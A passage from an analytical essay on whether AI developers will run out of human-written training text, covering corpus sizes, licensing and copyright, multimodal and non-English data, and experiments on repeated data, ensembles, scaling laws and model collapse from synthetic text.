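The largest training set on the list grew 2.4 times in the year between Llama 3 and Qwen3, matching the forecast rate. The models released in the summer of 2025 used fewer tokens than Qwen3. At the forecast rate, 10 trillion tokens in 2024 would grow to about 58 trillion in 2026 and 138 trillion in 2027. The list ends in August 2025, so it can't show whether developers kept up.

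The list gives 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which would change the assessment if it were reliable. But it gives only 23 trillion for the smaller gpt-oss-20b, released the same day. Epoch AI seems to have calculated the larger number from an estimate of the model's compute rather than taken it from a disclosure.

Developers who publish everything train on less text. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports about 11 trillion training tokens for SmolLM3 and about 6 trillion for Olmo 3, both models from 2025.

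These numbers do not all measure the same thing. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a language model for Tamil, separates the tokens left in a source after cleaning, the distinct tokens in the training set, and the tokens the model saw during training, including repeats. A developer's headline figure can be any of the three and can include synthetic data.

Taken at face value, Qwen3's corpus is about a third of the roughly 100 trillion different tokens that the 2024 estimate treats as usable. That is hard to reconcile with *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), which states in its introduction that developers have exhausted the high-quality public text used for the most advanced models. The paper's experiments measure the harm done by duplicates, not the supply of text. Both claims can be true only if "high-quality" means a much stricter selection than the 10 to 40%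 in the estimate.

For closed models, only estimates of compute are available. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. If all of that compute had gone into training on text at 20 tokens per parameter, the corpus would have had about 41 trillion tokens. In the 2024 forecast, the training run that exhausts the stock of text uses a hundred times as much compute as Grok 4. Epoch AI reports that training compute for leading language models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate it would grow a hundredfold in under three years, which again points to 2028. But growth may slow. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of only about 2.5 a year since 2024. If growth in training compute slowed to that pace, the date would move to about 2030.

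Epoch AI updated its view in *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned. The report keeps its estimate of the stock of text at 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens, estimates that datasets grow by a factor of 2.7 each year, and still expects that a single training run could use all public human-written text before 2030. But it no longer expects a shortage of human text to hold back scaling, because images, video and synthetic data could take its place, and because the newer kind of training for step-by-step reasoning needs little human text.

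### Text that exists but is off limits

A count of web pages includes pages whose owners do not want AI companies to use them. Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and colleagues audited the best and most used sources in three large training datasets. According to a December 2024 report in Nature, they found that the share of tokens that site owners had closed to crawlers rose from under 3% in 2023 to between 20 and 33% in 2024.

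That is a very fast change, but it has little direct effect on the forecast. Removing a third of the 300 trillion tokens brings forward the date when text runs out by less than six months. The loss is worse than that figure suggests, because owners of valuable text have the most reason to block crawlers. But blocking them does not affect copies that developers already have.

If developers could use only text that is free of copyright claims, the supply would be much smaller. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* describes two collections of such text. The Common Pile has 8 terabytes, or about 2 trillion tokens at 4 bytes per token, and the other collection also has 2 trillion tokens. Each is about one eighteenth the size of Qwen3's corpus.

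Courts will therefore affect the supply more than crawler settings will. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and eight more newspapers filed a similar suit in April 2024. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books, which gentic.news cites as evidence that the free web has ended for AI developers. The judge had already ruled that training on books the company had bought and scanned was fair use, so the case left books available to developers willing to buy copies.

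Licensing deals add little text. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI and Google were signing deals for material from Reddit and news outlets, and Semafor described such deals as worth millions. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that everything ever posted on Reddit amounts to about 600 billion tokens, which is under 2% of Qwen3's corpus. Companies that pay for this text are presumably buying quality, freshness or legal safety. Commissioning new text on a large scale would be far more expensive. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year, and their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

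### Private messages, images and video

People write more in private than in public. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook and Instagram hold around 1,000 trillion tokens, and messaging apps about the same. These figures are very rough. The team estimated the total for all platforms by dividing one platform's text by its share of internet traffic, which gives 3,000 trillion tokens when starting from Facebook but 140 trillion when starting from Reddit.

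Adding all this text to the public stock would delay exhaustion by about a year and a half. No developer could get it all, because it belongs to rival companies and its authors expected it to stay private. Some companies train on what their own users produce. Meta told Nature that it uses audio and images from its virtual-reality headsets, while the video-call company Zoom says in its terms of service that it will not train on customers' content.

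Converting images and video into text tokens involves even more guesswork. One study found that an image holds at least as much information as three tokens of text, while image software typically uses hundreds of tokens per image. Villalobos and colleagues chose 30 tokens for each image or second of video, which gives about 300 trillion tokens for images and 1,350 trillion for video. The video total appears to contain a mistake. Ten years of YouTube uploads, at a trillion seconds a year and 30 tokens a second, come to 300 trillion tokens, but the paper gives 100 trillion. Correcting this would roughly triple the video total. But if most of what a language model can use in a video is the speech, the right rate is only four or five tokens a second, and the total would be well below the published figure.

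Estimates of how much data images, video and audio would add differ. The Decoder reported that an earlier Epoch AI study estimated they could triple the available data, while Epoch AI later wrote of a factor of 10 or more. At the old growth rate, tripling the data would extend the supply by 1.3 years, and a tenfold increase would extend it by 2.6. In February 2024, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, calculated that a four-year-old has taken in 50 times as much data through the eyes as a language model gets from 10 trillion tokens. That comparison counts raw data, most of which is redundant. In experiments by Finzi and colleagues, over 99% of the information in small images was unpredictable detail, which is a reason not to treat a byte of video as equal to a byte of text.

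### Languages with little text

A worldwide total hides large differences between languages. For most of them, text is already scarce.

Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, compared with 49% for English, 6% for Spanish and 5% for Japanese, according to W3Techs figures cited by Stan (2026) in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*. If 1.3% of the indexed web's 510 trillion tokens were Chinese, there would be under 7 trillion Chinese tokens before any filtering. The total amount of Chinese writing is certainly larger, because much of it is inside apps such as WeChat and Douyin, whose owners do not share it with outside developers. Estimates of a language's share of the web are also unreliable. English makes up about 45% of pages in Common Crawl, but another survey put it at 20% of the web in 2023.

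In June 2026 China's National Data Administration published a plan to build validated training datasets by 2028 for manufacturing, energy, health care, finance, agriculture, self-driving cars and robots. These datasets are mostly records of specialized work, so the plan would do more for industrial uses than for the supply of ordinary Chinese prose. Stan reports that Chinese publishers have begun to forbid AI training on their material.

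The shortage has not kept Chinese companies from training large models. Alibaba's corpus is the largest disclosed in the table above, and a corpus of that size must rely heavily on other languages if the web figures are even roughly right. But Chinese developers still lack material on subjects that people write about only in Chinese.

Smaller languages have fewer options when text runs short. *Continued Pretraining of FinBERT on Finnish Histopathological Reports* (2026) notes that much less text is freely available in Finnish than in English, and that it is hard to find large sources not already used to train the existing Finnish model. The project's own medical records contained about 43 million tokens.

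The tightest limit applies to text from a period that has ended. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) gathered 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918 to train models without later knowledge. The corpus provides 19.2 distinct tokens per parameter for the 349-million-parameter model, almost exactly the recommended ratio, but it is too small for the larger models. It can grow only if more surviving text is digitized.

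### What people in the field predicted

Dario Amodei gave the stall a 10% chance in 2023, and it has not happened so far. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that a new model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, took first place on Epoch's index of AI capabilities in September 2026. Amodei thought continued progress was likely, but a single outcome can't show whether 10% was the right number. *Elon Musk says AI has already gobbled up all human-produced data* (Rogelberg, 2025) recounts that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a conference in 2023 that the company would run out of text. Altman expected OpenAI to manage once models could write good training data themselves.

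Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later left it, told the NeurIPS conference in December 2024 that the field had reached "peak data". He compared data to a fossil fuel and said that training on ever more internet text would end. Alibaba doubled the size of its training corpus between September 2024 and April 2025, so Sutskever was wrong if he meant that corpora had stopped growing. His broader point, that developers would have to look for other ways to improve their models, fits Epoch AI's later view much better.

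Elon Musk said in January 2025 that AI training had exhausted "the cumulative sum of human knowledge" during the previous year. No count of available text supports this. The largest disclosed training datasets at the time had under 20 trillion tokens, while the indexed web alone had an estimated 100 trillion usable tokens, and most private records had not been used.

In the latest of these predictions, *A Stargate for Data* (July 2026), Will Depue of OpenAI argued that AI companies are entering a "data-limited regime" and will spend over $100 billion a year on data by 2030. He puts current spending with outside suppliers at about $7 billion, so spending would have to nearly double every year. Depue describes the internet as a one-time subsidy, decades of writing that happened to be free and digital. He cites the estimate of 300 trillion tokens of useful public text, so his essay is not independent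 evidence of how much text exists. His main concern is knowledge that exists only in private files or in people's heads, such as how a company handles an unusual case. To get it, developers would have to license archives, buy companies or pay experts to set problems.

This is a version of the cost claim, and whether the spending happens will not be clear until 2030. In a comment under the essay, one reader objected that companies with valuable records have little reason to sell them to a developer that could then offer the same expertise to their competitors. The reader instead suggested a model that learns on the job inside each company and passes nothing back to the developer. Depue accepts that someone may find a method that needs far less data, but he considers such progress too slow and unpredictable to plan around. He adds that no method can learn from records that do not exist.

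## Experiments that hold the corpus fixed and add compute

Researchers hold the corpus fixed and add compute to find the lowest loss that the corpus allows, which the single-epoch runs of 2022 could not show. They can use the compute for more epochs, larger models, several models at once or rewritten copies of the text. The results directly test the information claim, because if a better method gets a lower loss from the same text, the earlier limit came from the method rather than the text. They also affect the supply claim, because the estimate of 300 trillion effective tokens assumes that developers can benefit from training on each text several times.

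### Repeating text with the usual settings

Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues ran the best-known early experiments of this kind for *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* in 2023. They trained models on the same text for many epochs and compared the results with training on fresh text. According to the summary in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026), repeated text was nearly as good as fresh text for up to about four epochs. Further repetition brought worthwhile gains until roughly 16 epochs, and the gains ended altogether at about 40.

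Muennighoff's team described this with a formula for effective data, counted in fresh tokens:

effective data = D × [1 + R*(1 − e^(−r/R*))]

Here D is the number of distinct tokens and r is the number of extra passes after the first. The extra passes together can't be worth more than R* passes over fresh text, however many there are. Setting R* to 15 reproduces the pattern well. Four epochs are then worth 3.7 epochs of fresh text, 16 are worth 10.5, and 40 are worth 14.9 out of a possible 16.

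### A lower floor from the same 200 million tokens

The formula assumes that an extra pass over the data never raises the loss, which is false. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) points out that Muennighoff's team had seen the loss rise in some runs and left most of those runs out of the fit. The paper investigates how low the loss can go with limited text and unlimited compute.

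Researchers trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens from DCLM, a public collection of web text. With the standard settings, extra compute soon stopped helping. A model with 300 million parameters improved over the early epochs, then got worse as it overfitted. Even with the best number of epochs for each size, the model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million. The best loss with these settings was 3.75, which could easily have been mistaken for the limit of the corpus.

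The remedy was much stronger weight decay, a standard safeguard against overfitting. At each training step, the software adjusts the parameters to fit the text and also shrinks every parameter by a tiny fraction. A parameter stays large only if the text keeps moving it in the same direction. A pattern found in many documents does this, while a quirk of one passage has an effect only when that passage is repeated. Developers commonly set weight decay to 0.1, a value carried over from the training of GPT-3 in 2020. With a typical step size of 0.001, this shrinks each parameter by 0.01% per step. Kim and colleagues found that the best value for their two largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual one.

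With weight decay, step size and number of epochs tuned separately for each model, larger models were always better. The losses followed

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is the number of parameters in billions. An unlimited model would therefore reach 3.43. The exponent is three times the 0.34 of the 2022 scaling law, so the remaining penalty for a finite model shrinks much faster.

Kim and colleagues reduced the loss further by ensembling, or training several models separately and combining their predictions. The models had the same design and training text, but different random starting parameters and a different order of documents. Averaging helps because the models make partly different mistakes. One theory, taken from earlier work on image classifiers, is that data often contain several clues to the same answer, and each separately trained model tends to learn a different one. An ensemble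 of just three models with 300 million parameters each had a lower loss than the estimated minimum for a single model of any size.

| Recipe on 200 million tokens | Loss | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, best run | 3.75 | 1 |
| One regularised model of unlimited size | 3.43 | 2.29 |
| Unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models | 3.34 | |
| The same, with settings tuned for ensembles | 3.27 | |
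| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 | 5.17 |

The tuned ensemble used more epochs and less weight decay, so each member was more overfitted than the best single model. Data efficiency here means how many times as much text the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss. To match the joint recipe in the last row, the standard recipe would need a little over a billion tokens instead of 200 million.

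Kim and colleagues trained ensembles of up to five members at each of four model sizes, extrapolated each series to an unlimited number of members, and then extrapolated those four results to unlimited model size. An error in the first extrapolation carries over into the second. The gains they measured directly were smaller but still substantial. Their best single model was 2.09 times as data-efficient as the standard recipe, and an ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each was 3.75 times as efficient.

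Running an ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute as running one. To avoid this, the team had an ensemble of eight write text, then trained a single new model on that text and the original corpus. This is a form of distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher. The student had 300 million parameters and reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best ordinary model of the same size. Even when the teacher was a single 300-million-parameter model, a student of the same size clearly outperformed it.

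That does not violate the data processing inequality. The student learned from the original corpus and from the teacher's text, which contained no information about the world that the corpus lacked. The standard recipe had left some of the corpus's information unused.

The method also helped with specialized text. Kim and colleagues further trained an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while one model trained with the original settings on all 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. They call this a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, but much of it comes from ordinary tuning. Smaller batches and repeated passes had already raised a single model from 30.6% to 35.8%, and the run on 73 billion tokens did not get the same tuning.

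### Hundreds of epochs

The NanoGPT Slowrun benchmark is a contest to reach the lowest loss with 100 million tokens of web text and unlimited compute. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that trains a model with 1.8 billion parameters for hundreds of epochs. Most of the team works at Q Labs, which runs the benchmark.

Their method collects many models from a few long runs instead of training each from scratch. Every two epochs, it lowers the step size until the model settles, saves a copy, and raises the step size again so the model moves to a different solution. After a warm-up period, each new copy also learns to match the probabilities that the previous copy gave to every possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than the correct token alone because they indicate which wrong answers were nearly right. Finally, the method uses a small set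 of held-out text to set each copy's weight in the combined prediction, which departs slightly from a strictly fixed corpus.

| Training on 100 million tokens | Epochs in total | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 3.802 |
| One model | 4 | 3.365 |
| Eight independent models | 256 | 3.048 |
| q0 | 256 | 3.003 |
| q0, larger run | 960 | 2.987 |

The eight independent models were already about 10 times as data-efficient as the benchmark's own starting recipe, and the largest q0 run was about 12.9 times as data-efficient. The 12.9 figure is not directly comparable with the 5.17 reported by Kim and colleagues, because the starting recipes differ. Learning from the previous copy accounted for 0.025 of the loss at 256 epochs.

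The table also suggests how the loss approaches a floor when data is limited. Going from one epoch to four lowered the loss by 0.44, while going from 256 epochs to 960 with the same method lowered it by 0.016. More compute still helps, but using it this way yields less and less improvement from the same 100 million tokens. A different method could again lower the floor.

### Diffusion models and a weak baseline

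Diffusion language models once looked like such a method. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* uses 21,345 training runs to estimate how many epochs these models can train for before the loss rises. For a model with 10 billion parameters and a trillion distinct tokens, the fitted formula gives about 1,100 epochs. This is an extrapolation, but other studies had also found that diffusion models beat ordinary ones when both train on the same scarce text.

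Those comparisons gave both kinds of model a weight decay of 0.1. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, reran the contest on 100 million tokens with stronger weight decay. These are their losses for models with 257 million parameters:

| Weight decay | Ordinary model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Usual (0.1) | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

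The diffusion model's lead of 0.28 disappeared, and its loss was now 0.06 higher than the ordinary model's. This does not show that it is worse, because its measured loss is only an upper bound on the true value. The two kinds of model were also comparable at 140 million and 664 million parameters. Most of the apparent advantage had come from comparing diffusion models with badly overfitted ordinary models.

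One part of the diffusion approach still helps in ordinary training. Diffusion models learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens, and Xu and colleagues adapted this by also training an ordinary model to predict the next token from a copy of the passage with some tokens hidden. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the loss fell from 3.347 to 3.317. Across corpora of 200 to 400 million tokens, they estimate that the change is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much text. The gain was spread over many tokens, and the largest improvements tended to follow messy text, such as rare names or web pages that mix scripts.

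### When repetition does harm

All these experiments repeat the entire corpus evenly. Real web collections contain some documents many times and most only once, because filters miss duplicates. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* imitates this uneven repetition. In each run, 90% of the training tokens came from documents used once, and the other 10% came from a pool of documents repeated R times. The pool was smaller when R was higher, which kept the repeated share at 10%.

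The damage was greatest at intermediate values of R. For a model with 344 million parameters, the worst case was when a tenth of the training text came from a pool of 4.5 million tokens repeated about 155 times. A run without repetition would have reached the same loss with 67% of the compute, so the repetition wasted a third of it. For a model with 34 million parameters, the worst case was about 1,400 repeats of only 50,000 tokens, which wasted 19%. A large pool repeated a few times is almost like fresh text, and a tiny pool repeated thousands of times takes little capacity to memorize. A pool between these extremes is small enough to memorize, but large enough that memorizing it crowds out more useful learning. This explanation is an interpretation, although a simple linear regression with duplicated examples also showed the most damage at intermediate repetition.

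"Destroys" is a strong word for these results, since the peak losses were only 1.0 to 4.2% higher than without repetition. These increases are equivalent to so much compute because loss falls so slowly with compute at this stage. The conversion also relies on a three-constant curve fitted to six runs. The formula for the most damaging number of repeats fails for large models, giving less than one repeat at 70 billion parameters.

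Repetition works much better when the repeated text is what the developer most wants the model to learn. Sedova and colleagues mixed scarce text, such as 50 million tokens of German, with unlimited English in more than 2,000 runs. The models reached their lowest loss on German after up to 15 to 20 passes through the German text, well past the four epochs of the 2023 rule. The fresh English delayed overfitting. Larger models overfitted sooner but reached lower losses before that point.

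Sedova and colleagues also compared strict and loose quality filters. After 30 billion training tokens, a model trained on the top 1% of a web collection, repeated many times, had a loss of 2.80 on high-quality text. A model trained on the top 10% had a lower loss, 2.33. A developer who runs short of the best text may therefore do better to loosen the filter a little than to repeat that text many times.

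### The Compute-Data law

With so many ways to spend compute on the same text, developers need to know how much each is worth. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, extended the 2022 law to cover this. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion distinct tokens, and added up to 120 billion tokens of repeated or paraphrased text. Their Compute-Data law is

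L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β

D′ is the number of added tokens, and η is the worth of an added token relative to a fresh one. It starts near 1 and falls as D′ grows, following the same saturating curve as in 2023. If a developer adds text without end, the total effective data approaches D(1 + R*). The 2023 formula made the ceiling R* a constant, but Qin and colleagues found that it varies:

R* = K × (D/N)^ρ × N^σ

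The reported constants for repetition are log K = 10.93, ρ = −0.42 and σ = −0.41. The logarithm is natural, so K is about 56,000. We can check the base against the reported model size at which repetition overtakes paraphrasing, which is 94 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. The rounded constants give 87 million parameters with natural logarithms and more than 10²⁰ with base 10.

Take a model with 600 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, or 12 billion tokens:

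R* = 56,000 × 20^(−0.42) × (6 × 10⁸)^(−0.41) ≈ 4.0

Unlimited repetition would make this corpus worth five times its size and halve the data penalty, from about 0.68 to 0.34. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens, the same calculation gives an R* of about 1.5, so the corpus could be worth at most 2.5 times its size. That model is nearly 12 times as large as any Qin and colleagues trained, so the second estimate extrapolates well beyond the fitted range.

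The first few repeats are also worth less to the larger model. Three extra passes count as 2.1 passes over fresh text for the smaller model and 1.3 for the larger one. Getting 90% of the possible benefit takes about 2.3R* extra passes. Qin and colleagues conclude that the old rule of four epochs suits only models of around 3 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter, but the rounded constants give closer to six epochs at that size and a little over four at 7 billion.

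The law separates three situations. Compute is the limit while extra passes over the corpus still lower the loss. Once they stop helping, only new text or a larger model can lower it further. When new text stops helping too, the model is too small. As models and corpora grow together, the first situation covers a narrower range, and spare compute becomes a poorer substitute for text.

Paraphrasing gave a more uneven result. A model with 1.7 billion parameters rewrote each document up to 16 times, for example as questions and answers or as a table. The fitted constants give these ceilings at 20 tokens per parameter:

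| Parameters | R* for repetition | R* for paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 14 | 35 |
| 600 million | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 1.5 | 0.03 |

Paraphrasing clearly helped more than repetition in models below about 50 million parameters, and repetition clearly helped more above about 190 million. The low ceiling for large models may be due more to the small model that did the rewriting than to rewriting in general, and earlier studies of rewritten text reported large gains. Qin and colleagues also left the compute used to write the paraphrases out of their totals.

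The law cannot represent overfitting because η is never negative, so added text never raises the loss. A rival law by Lovelace and colleagues, which Qin's team mentions, includes a separate penalty for overfitting.

### What more text would be worth at large scale

The same experiments provide an estimate of how much new text would still help a leading developer. Suppose a corpus grows from 15 trillion tokens, the size of Llama 3's, to 300 trillion. With the Compute-Data law's one-epoch constants, B = 16,597 and β = 0.435, the data penalty falls from 0.031 to 0.008.

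Kim and colleagues' curve for the standard recipe gives a different result, with an exponent of about 0.23 and an irreducible loss of about 1.89. Together with the loss of 3.75 at 200 million tokens, these values imply a data penalty of roughly 1.30/D^0.23, where D is in billions of tokens. The penalty falls from 0.14 to 0.07.

Xu and colleagues provide a third curve. The usual scaling law adds a penalty for finite model size to a penalty for finite data, which implies that going from 100 million to 400 million tokens lowers the loss by the same amount for every model. In their runs, the extra text helped large models more, presumably because small ones could not make use of it. Their alternative, SoftQ, couples the two penalties. It predicted losses at 400 million tokens with a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the usual form. For a model of unlimited size, SoftQ becomes 0.306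 + 2.249/D^0.125, again with D in billions.

| Law | Largest corpus in the fit | Data penalty at 15 trillion | Data penalty at 300 trillion | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected 2022 law | 500 billion | 0.032 | 0.011 | 0.02 |
| Qin and colleagues, one epoch | 30 billion | 0.031 | 0.008 | 0.02 |
| Kim and colleagues, standard recipe | 1.6 billion | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Xu and colleagues, unlimited size | 0.4 billion | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

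The estimates of the gain differ by a factor of ten, from 0.02, which raises the probability of the correct token by about 2% on average, to 0.21, which raises it by about 23%. The laws describe different training recipes, which explains some of the disagreement, but most of it probably comes from extrapolating the laws so far. The target of 300 trillion tokens is 10,000 times the largest corpus in Qin's experiments and nearly 190,000 times the largest in Kim's.

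Small changes in the fit have large effects when it is extrapolated this far. Qin and colleagues dropped the 15 worst-fitting of their 356 runs. With none dropped, β is 0.30, and with 30 dropped it is 0.48. With twenty times more text, 41% of the data penalty would remain in the first case and 24% in the second. When they fitted the law to their two smallest model sizes and predicted the loss of the larger ones, the typical error was about 8%. At a loss of 3, that is 0.24, or ten times the gain their law predicts from increasing the data from 15 to 300 trillion tokens.

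The estimates of irreducible loss are no more reliable. Kim's curves put it between 1.89 and 1.96, while SoftQ puts it at 0.306, although both teams used web text from DCLM. At 15 trillion tokens, SoftQ predicts a total loss of 0.98, about half the minimum that Kim's curves imply for any amount of text. Both fit small corpora well, so data from small corpora are evidently not enough to choose between them.

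Even with an exact forecast of loss, we would not know what the models could do. Loss was a decent guide to ability within these experiments. In Qin's runs, models with the same loss did about equally well on tests of reading and common sense, whether their extra text was repeated or paraphrased. But models this small can handle only easy tests, and a gain on such a test can be misleading. When Xu and colleagues added hidden tokens to their largest model's training, its score on a set of yes-or-no questions rose from 45% to 55%, from slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing to slightly above it.

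Data efficiency also depends on the measure used. Mandal and colleagues estimate the data efficiency of their largest run at 12.9 times by loss and 16 times by average accuracy on three tests. On the individual tests, it ranged from about 13 to 20 times.

### Whether the savings last

The practical importance of all this work depends on whether a method that saves text at 200 million tokens still does so at trillions. Kim and colleagues think it probably does. They repeated their experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the joint recipe stayed more than five times as efficient as the standard one throughout. The fitted curves had nearly equal exponents and nearly equal irreducible losses. If both were exactly equal, the efficiency would be

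(A₁/A₂)^(1/α)

where A₁ and A₂ are the numerators of the data penalties for the standard and improved recipes. The size of the corpus does not appear in this expression, so a fivefold saving would remain fivefold at any scale.

However, the fitted irreducible losses differ by up to 0.07, which is too much to support a claim about trillions of tokens. On the standard curve, a fivefold saving at 15 trillion tokens lowers loss by about 0.045, so the difference could cancel the saving or make it much larger. Kim and colleagues call their analysis preliminary, and each curve has three constants fitted to four points.

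Qin's results suggest a smaller gain from repeating data. In the formula for R*, the effects of model size almost cancel, so the ceiling depends mainly on the size of the corpus, D, and falls as D^(−0.42). At 15 trillion tokens it would be about 0.2 for a model of any size, so endless repetition would add the equivalent of only 3 trillion fresh tokens. If that held, the world's roughly 100 trillion usable tokens would be equivalent to about 110 trillion instead of 300 trillion, and the data would be forecast to run out about a year earlier.

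Kim and colleagues found that, for a model of a given size, the best number of epochs rises as the corpus grows. In the diffusion experiments, models also trained for more epochs before overfitting when the corpus was larger. Qin's team cites a mathematical analysis of linear regression by Yan and colleagues, titled *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*. These findings conflict with Qin's less than they seem to, because a model can make many passes over a corpus without getting worse and still gain little from them.

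The results conflict more directly when model and corpus grow in proportion. Kim and colleagues found that the best number of epochs stayed at about 16 from 150 million parameters up to 1.4 billion. Over the same range, Qin's formula lowers the ceiling on what repetition can add from about 22 to about 9. Differences in training may explain part of the conflict. Kim's team searched for the best weight decay separately at each size of model and corpus, allowing values up to 6.4, and used small batches because they gave a lower loss. Qin's team ran its main search at two model sizes with values up to 1.6, searched only nearby settings at the other sizes, and kept its batches eight times as large as Kim's. If Qin's large runs needed more careful tuning than they got, repetition would look less useful at scale than it is.

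The two teams also use different baselines. Kim's standard recipe already repeats its text, so the fivefold figure measures what better regularisation and ensembling add to repetition. Qin's ceiling measures what repetition adds to a single pass, and doesn't measure the effect of ensembles. Repetition may lose most of its value on very large corpora while ensembles keep theirs. Testing this would require training well-tuned ensembles on at least tens of billions of distinct tokens. Qin's experiments, with no ensembles and no model above 600 million parameters, already took more than 250,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips.

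## Experiments with training data written by models

A language model can write as much text as anyone is willing to pay for. If models learned from this text as well as they learn from human writing, the size of the web would no longer limit how much training data is available. Experiments that replace human text with generated text have given alarming results, while those that add generated text to human text have given encouraging ones, and this difference in method largely explains why the results differ.

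### Model collapse

Model collapse appears even in a very simple model, a bell curve described by its mean and its variance (the average squared distance from the mean). Suppose we fit a bell curve to 100 measurements, draw 100 new numbers from that curve, discard the old ones, fit a second curve to the new numbers, and keep repeating this.

Each fit slightly underestimates the spread. The mean of a sample lies in the middle of that particular sample, so the 100 numbers are closer to it than to the mean of the curve they came from. On average, the estimated variance is 99/100 of the true one. The next generation starts from the narrower curve and loses another 1%, so the share of the variance expected to remain after 100 generations is

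0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

A standard correction, dividing by 99 instead of 100, removes this average loss but doesn't prevent collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that even with the corrected estimate, the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1. Chance errors multiply, so a variance that rises by 20% and then falls by 20% ends at 96% of where it began. After 100 generations, a typical run has about 36% of its variance left with the correction and about 13% without it. With the correction, a few runs with very large variances keep the average variance constant.

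Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, showed that the number of generations before collapse grows roughly in proportion to the sample size. If each model copies the word frequencies in its training text and writes a new text of the same length, a word disappears for good the first time a model happens not to use it. By their formula, a word that occurs 100 times in the original text is almost certain to survive ten generations. A word that occurs ten times has at least an 82% chance, and a word that occurs once has at least a 16% chance. The damage therefore starts with rare words and facts, which a corpus already covers poorly.

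Shumailov's team also tested a language model, Meta's OPT-125m, which has 125 million parameters. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, had it write a continuation for every passage of 64 tokens, trained the next model on those continuations, and repeated the process. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss and can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Training on the real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. In later generations, trained only on generated text, perplexity was 20 to 28 points higher. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, performance degraded only slightly.

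This test was harsher than necessary because the team generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of drawing at random. Beam search removes unusual text in every generation, in addition to the sampling error in the bell-curve example. However, repetitive output does not fully explain the result, since perplexity roughly doubled when Shumailov and colleagues penalized repeated phrases.

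### Keeping the original data

In the bell-curve example, collapse depends on discarding the old numbers. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares adding to the old data with replacing it.

Their mathematical case is linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. The first model learns from real examples, and each later model learns from the previous model's answers with fresh random noise added. If each new batch replaces the old one, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total after n generations is n times the error of the first model. If the batches accumulate, batch number i makes up only 1/i of the data. Its noise shifts the fit by only 1/i as much, and because the error is squared, it contributes 1/i² as much error. The total, relative to the first model, is

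1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² < π²/6 ≈ 1.64

In an intermediate case, where the data set grows but contains only the latest model's answers, the error grows slowly but without limit.

| Training data | Error after 100 generations (first model = 1) |
|---|---|
| Latest batch only, fixed size | 100 |
| Latest model's answers only, growing size | about 5 |
| Original data and all later batches | 1.63 |

So keeping the original data limits the damage, but it doesn't make the generated data useful, because in this case the first model, trained only on real examples, is still the best.

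The team then trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories with 470 million tokens. When new stories replaced the old ones, the loss rose from generation to generation. When new stories were added to the old ones, the loss stayed level or fell. The fall may simply reflect longer training, since each model made one pass over its data and a larger collection meant more training steps. The "original" data were also synthetic, because OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written TinyStories.

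Accumulation worked less well for images. For a model trained on photographs of faces, the error still rose, though much more slowly than with replacement, and the generated faces no longer seemed to include details such as glasses.

What developers do is much closer to accumulating data than to replacing it. They can keep their old copies of the web, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues point out that Meta's training sets grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for the first Llama to 15 trillion for the third. People also keep writing new text, which the experiments leave out. A newcomer starting from today's web would be in a worse position, because old pages seem to disappear about as fast as new ones appear. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that whoever collected text before chatbots became common has an advantage.

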